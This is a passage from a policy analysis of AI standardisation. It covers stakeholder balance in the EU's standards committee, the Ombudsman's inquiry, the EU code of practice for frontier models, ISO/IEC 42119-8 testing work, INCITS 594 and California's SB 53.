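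In the dashboard that ETUC published, JTC 21 replies that it uses international work wherever possible to limit divergence and save time. Observers from Japan and Canada also attended its November 2025 plenary. Its reply is a good answer for subjects such as logging and vocabulary. For risk management, the divergence comes mainly from the law, so rewording the European standard would not remove it. ISO and IEC could reduce it by writing a standard on harm to people, which other countries might also find useful.

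### Who should decide about fundamental rights

Civil society groups doubt that technical committees should settle questions of fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents to be public.

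The European Commission replied that translating the law into technical specifications requires industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It added that consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations all follow the committee's work. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU funds these organisations. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. These amounts cover all their standardisation work, of which AI is only a part.

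The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ETUC says only 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded and warns that the sample may not be representative. If 74 of the respondents belonged to those groups and all 49 non-respondents worked for industry, the groups would make up only 38% of eligible participants. The "independent" category could also include consultants with industry clients, so the complaint asked for their names.

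Participation is also a poor measure of influence. The Commission says ECOS, the environmental organisation, appears to be monitoring the work without joining the technical discussions. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for such groups to contribute.

Even if committees were more representative, it would still be an open question whether they should decide how much discrimination is acceptable. The Commission says the process has safeguards, since it reviews every standard before citing it, and member states and Parliament can object afterwards. The request also requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights and to report how they ensured that the standards comply with EU law on those rights.

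These safeguards work better against a standard that contradicts the Act than against one that leaves providers to set their own limits, because the Act sets no numerical limits either. The Commission also says that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets its legal objectives. Civil society groups are therefore right that better-balanced committees alone will not settle what the limits should be. Lawmakers or the Commission would have to set them for particular uses.

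### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) announced an investigation into transparency, inclusiveness and accountability. A main legal question was how closely the Commission must supervise the standards bodies. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice had referred to "detailed monitoring" of their work. The Commission accepted this responsibility and described its role before, during and after the drafting of standards.

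The Commission was less willing to disclose the committee's files. It argued that a draft standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so the 2024 judgment on access to harmonised standards does not apply. It also argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission said it did not hold documents on the committee's membership and ongoing work, although five officials in its AI Office unit could read the committee's folders on CEN-CENELEC's platform.

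In May 2026 the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for its constructive engagement (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, 2026).

For now, outside analysts have their best chance of changing a draft during the public enquiry. They can comment without belonging to a standards body, but they must submit their comments through a national one. ETUC warns that some countries close their consultations before the official deadline, so comments sent in the final week may be too late.

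## What was done about standards for frontier models

The requested European standards do not cover the duties of frontier developers. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for those duties, and standards committees, government institutes and an industry group have started work of their own.

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess (myctrl.tools, *Article 55.2*).

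The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) came out on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern Article 53. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55 and applies only to the most capable models. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote that chapter in nine months, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

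### How the safety chapter fills gaps in the standards

Companies that sign the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. ISO 31000 names none of these, and NIST's generative AI profile leaves out loss of control. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as concentration of power.

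For each named risk, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and adds a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Judging the overall risk is an improvement on most developers' own frameworks, which accept or reject risks one at a time.

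However, the code does not set numerical thresholds for risk tiers. Suppose two developers test whether biology graduates can complete a dangerous procedure with a model's help. One sets its critical tier at a success rate of 20% and the other at 60%. If graduates succeed 40% of the time with either model, only the first developer needs stronger safeguards. Both developers could be following the code if they can justify their tiers.

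Developers have to send the justification for their risk criteria to the Commission's AI Office, along with the conditions under which it would no longer hold. An official who reads two developers' reports can ask why one tolerates much more risk than the other. A company that follows ISO 31000 on its own initiative does not have to explain its criteria to any authority.

The code also accepts rough estimates of risk, such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. A matrix that combines such estimates can rank a rare catastrophe below wrong information about refunds, as in the earlier example. This matters less under the code because a signatory has to decide separately whether each named risk is acceptable, so a low ranking cannot remove a named risk from consideration.

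The code goes furthest beyond the ISO/IEC risk standards on outside evaluation. Before release, independent evaluators must test the model, with access, as appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. After release, the company must give an adequate number of evaluators free access, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

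The code allows two exceptions to outside testing before release. A company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may proceed, but must take the added uncertainty into account. A company may also skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model on the market before the code came out can serve as the reference if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference could therefore be a model that no outsider ever tested. But the newer model must score essentially no higher than the reference on the relevant benchmarks, so this exception should rarely help a company releasing its most capable model yet.

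### Legal effect without a presumption

Under the code's terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission might consider the second developer's 60% tier too high. If a cited standard had prescribed that tier, the Commission would have to disprove conformity. Under the code, the developer can present its adherence as evidence, but the Commission would not have to overturn a presumption of conformity.

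Under Article 56 of the Act, the Commission may strengthen a code by approving it through an implementing act and giving it "general validity within the Union", according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, have only confirmed that the code is an adequate voluntary tool.

The European Commission's page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are not on the list, have the same legal duties as the signatories but must show compliance by other means. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

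Article 55 lets providers rely on a code until a harmonised standard "is published", but the presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, which took more than two months for EN 18286. Read literally, the article would leave providers unable to rely on either the code or the standard during that gap. It is also unclear whether a standard on one subject, such as model testing, would end reliance on the rest of the code. The Commission could settle both points in guidance before it requests any standards.

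### No request for a European standard

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

That date is realistic. The Commission sent its request on high-risk systems on 22 May 2023, and the first citation followed on 14 October 2026, almost 41 months later. At the same pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a first citation around the middle of 2030.

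Waiting has advantages, because by 2028 the AI Office will have read many companies' reports and will know which tests revealed something useful. A committee that started today might spend three years on tests that new models make obsolete. But waiting also means that companies must work for years with a document that offers less legal protection and leaves its more contested terms, such as "acceptable", open to dispute.

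International standards could matter before then because the code lets signatories rely on them where they cover its provisions. They currently cover few of the provisions on catastrophic risk.

### ISO/IEC 42119-8 and the testing of language models

The most relevant ISO/IEC project with a published scope is ISO/IEC 42119-8, on assessing the quality and safety of systems that generate text from text prompts. It covers benchmarking, in which testers score a system against fixed tasks or criteria, and red teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful behaviour. Singapore proposed the project, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*, and James Gealy of SaferAI edits it. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is contributing to the work on what makes a benchmark useful.

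In June 2026 ISO listed it as a newly registered project for which a working group had prepared a draft. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development. Work on a companion part about red teaming in general began in April 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*.

BSI's proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, identifies a gap in standards for testing AI. Two existing projects apply to every type of system but give only high-level guidance, while methods for testing language models are fragmented and hard to compare. The proposed project could considerably narrow this "too little detail" gap.

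The proposal will do less about catastrophic risks. It mentions hallucination, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data, but not weapons or loss of control. Red teaming could still reveal whether a model refuses to help with a weapon. The scope fits agents less well, because an agent can do damage through the programs it runs while its text looks harmless. The proposal also excludes attacks such as data poisoning.

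The drafters planned not to set quantitative minimums, such as a minimum number of test prompts. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. A tester who tries 100 random prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, while one who tries 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Both could report that they had tested the model, but the first would probably find nothing and the second would probably find a serious problem. One fixed number would not suit every test, but the standard could make reports comparable by requiring testers to state the smallest failure rate they could reliably have detected.

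### Earlier-stage projects and American work

Gealy also leads a preliminary ISO/IEC item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's May 2026 description. The title is promising because it includes the model itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 deals with the organisation. But a preliminary item is only a way to explore a subject. National bodies still have to vote to make it a project, and it has no published scope for an analyst to map anything against.

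Another ISO/IEC project, which ISO lists at the same stage as 42119-8, covers the data that an AI incident report should contain. It would help authorities compare reports but, judging by its title, would not settle which incidents companies must report, a gap that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identified.

The most direct response to the frontier gap is INCITS 594, an American project to develop a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the committee that runs the project, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to join it in June 2026. The planned framework covers the full cycle of risk management, so it could add the specific risks and criteria that ISO 31000 lacks.

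The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, backs the project. The announcement gives cybersecurity and biological threats as examples, and the Forum's *Our mission* describes a similar focus. Neither mentions loss of control. Of the EU code's four risks, loss of control is the easiest for this project to miss, so an analyst who reads the first draft should check that subject first.

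NIST is working on two of the gaps. It has outlined a standard on testing and evaluating AI, which could supply some of the methods that its risk framework leaves to the user. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to address more clearly how hard it is to specify the capabilities and risks of advanced general-purpose models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also developing voluntary guidelines on the security of AI agents, according to the Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). The guidelines could address the "outdated technology" gap in standards written for systems that only answer questions.

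### California's SB 53: describing the use of standards

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

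The law does not require a developer to adopt any standard. A company could truthfully write that it follows ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001. Readers would learn that it has a risk process, but not how likely a biological attack must be before the company stops a release, because neither standard sets such a limit.

The statement still has some value, because a company has to keep any specific promise it makes. If its framework commits it to a documented ISO 31000 review before every release and it skips one, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes more than $500 million a year. The company could avoid even this small risk by promising less, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the section on standards vague.

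Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a developer could declare that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The advocacy group is mostly right, because although the developer must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, nobody has the power to reject it. The group wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. A California State Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch".

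The clause on standards should become more useful as standards improve. If INCITS 594 becomes a national standard with a specific test for biological risks, the existing law will require developers to describe how they approach that standard. A company that ignores the test would have to admit this publicly or obscure it with vague wording.

SB 53 contains something closer to a presumption of conformity, but only for incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow that document then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. An ISO standard could not be designated, because the document must be federal.

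### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Legitimacy | Technical knowledge | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal committees | Slow; often years for one standard | Open to many countries and interests, but industry is the largest group | Depends on which experts join | Presumption of conformity if the Commission requests and cites the standard |
| Government institutes | Fast for guidance and tests | Public bodies, mostly in rich countries | High; some test frontier models themselves | None unless a law refers to their work |
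| Industry bodies | Fast | Weak, since companies help write rules for themselves | High; members know their own models | None directly, but SB 53 makes developers address industry-consensus practices |
| EU code of practice | Nine months to draft | Drafters appointed by the Commission; companies choose whether to sign | High among the drafters | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |

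*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) tried to combine these strengths. It proposed that the government institutes set up to test advanced AI should also help write standards, and rated three ways of organising this:

- A group of allied governments would be responsive and expert but have low legitimacy. It would suit safety thresholds for frontier models.
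- A group that included China would be fairly responsive and fairly legitimate. It would suit plans for responding to incidents.
- Work through the ISO/IEC committee SC 42 would have high legitimacy but be slow and lack expertise. It would suit common terms and technical interfaces.

The allied governments could later submit their standards to SC 42. These ratings are the proposal's own judgements. The low rating for expertise now seems too harsh, because people who work on frontier risks edit some of the committee's drafts.

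The plan was partly carried out. The institutes ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and the proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 cites those tests and related open-source tools, so their testing practice reached a formal committee within about a year. Shared safety thresholds, the plan's main example for allied governments, did not. The American institute has meanwhile become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose guidelines are voluntary.

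INCITS 594 follows a similar path from an industry body to a formal committee. This is a good way to use companies' knowledge, as long as outsiders join early enough to question what the companies leave out. Companies know best which tests they can run before a release, but they also have the strongest reason to prefer tests their models will pass.

The EU code is the most useful of these documents for a frontier developer that has to act now. It names the risks and requires the developer to make a decision and explain it to an authority. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's safety chapter may indicate what the world will come to expect of frontier developers. The chapter's influence outside the EU will depend partly on whether companies are willing to apply it to models they sell there.

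The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse".
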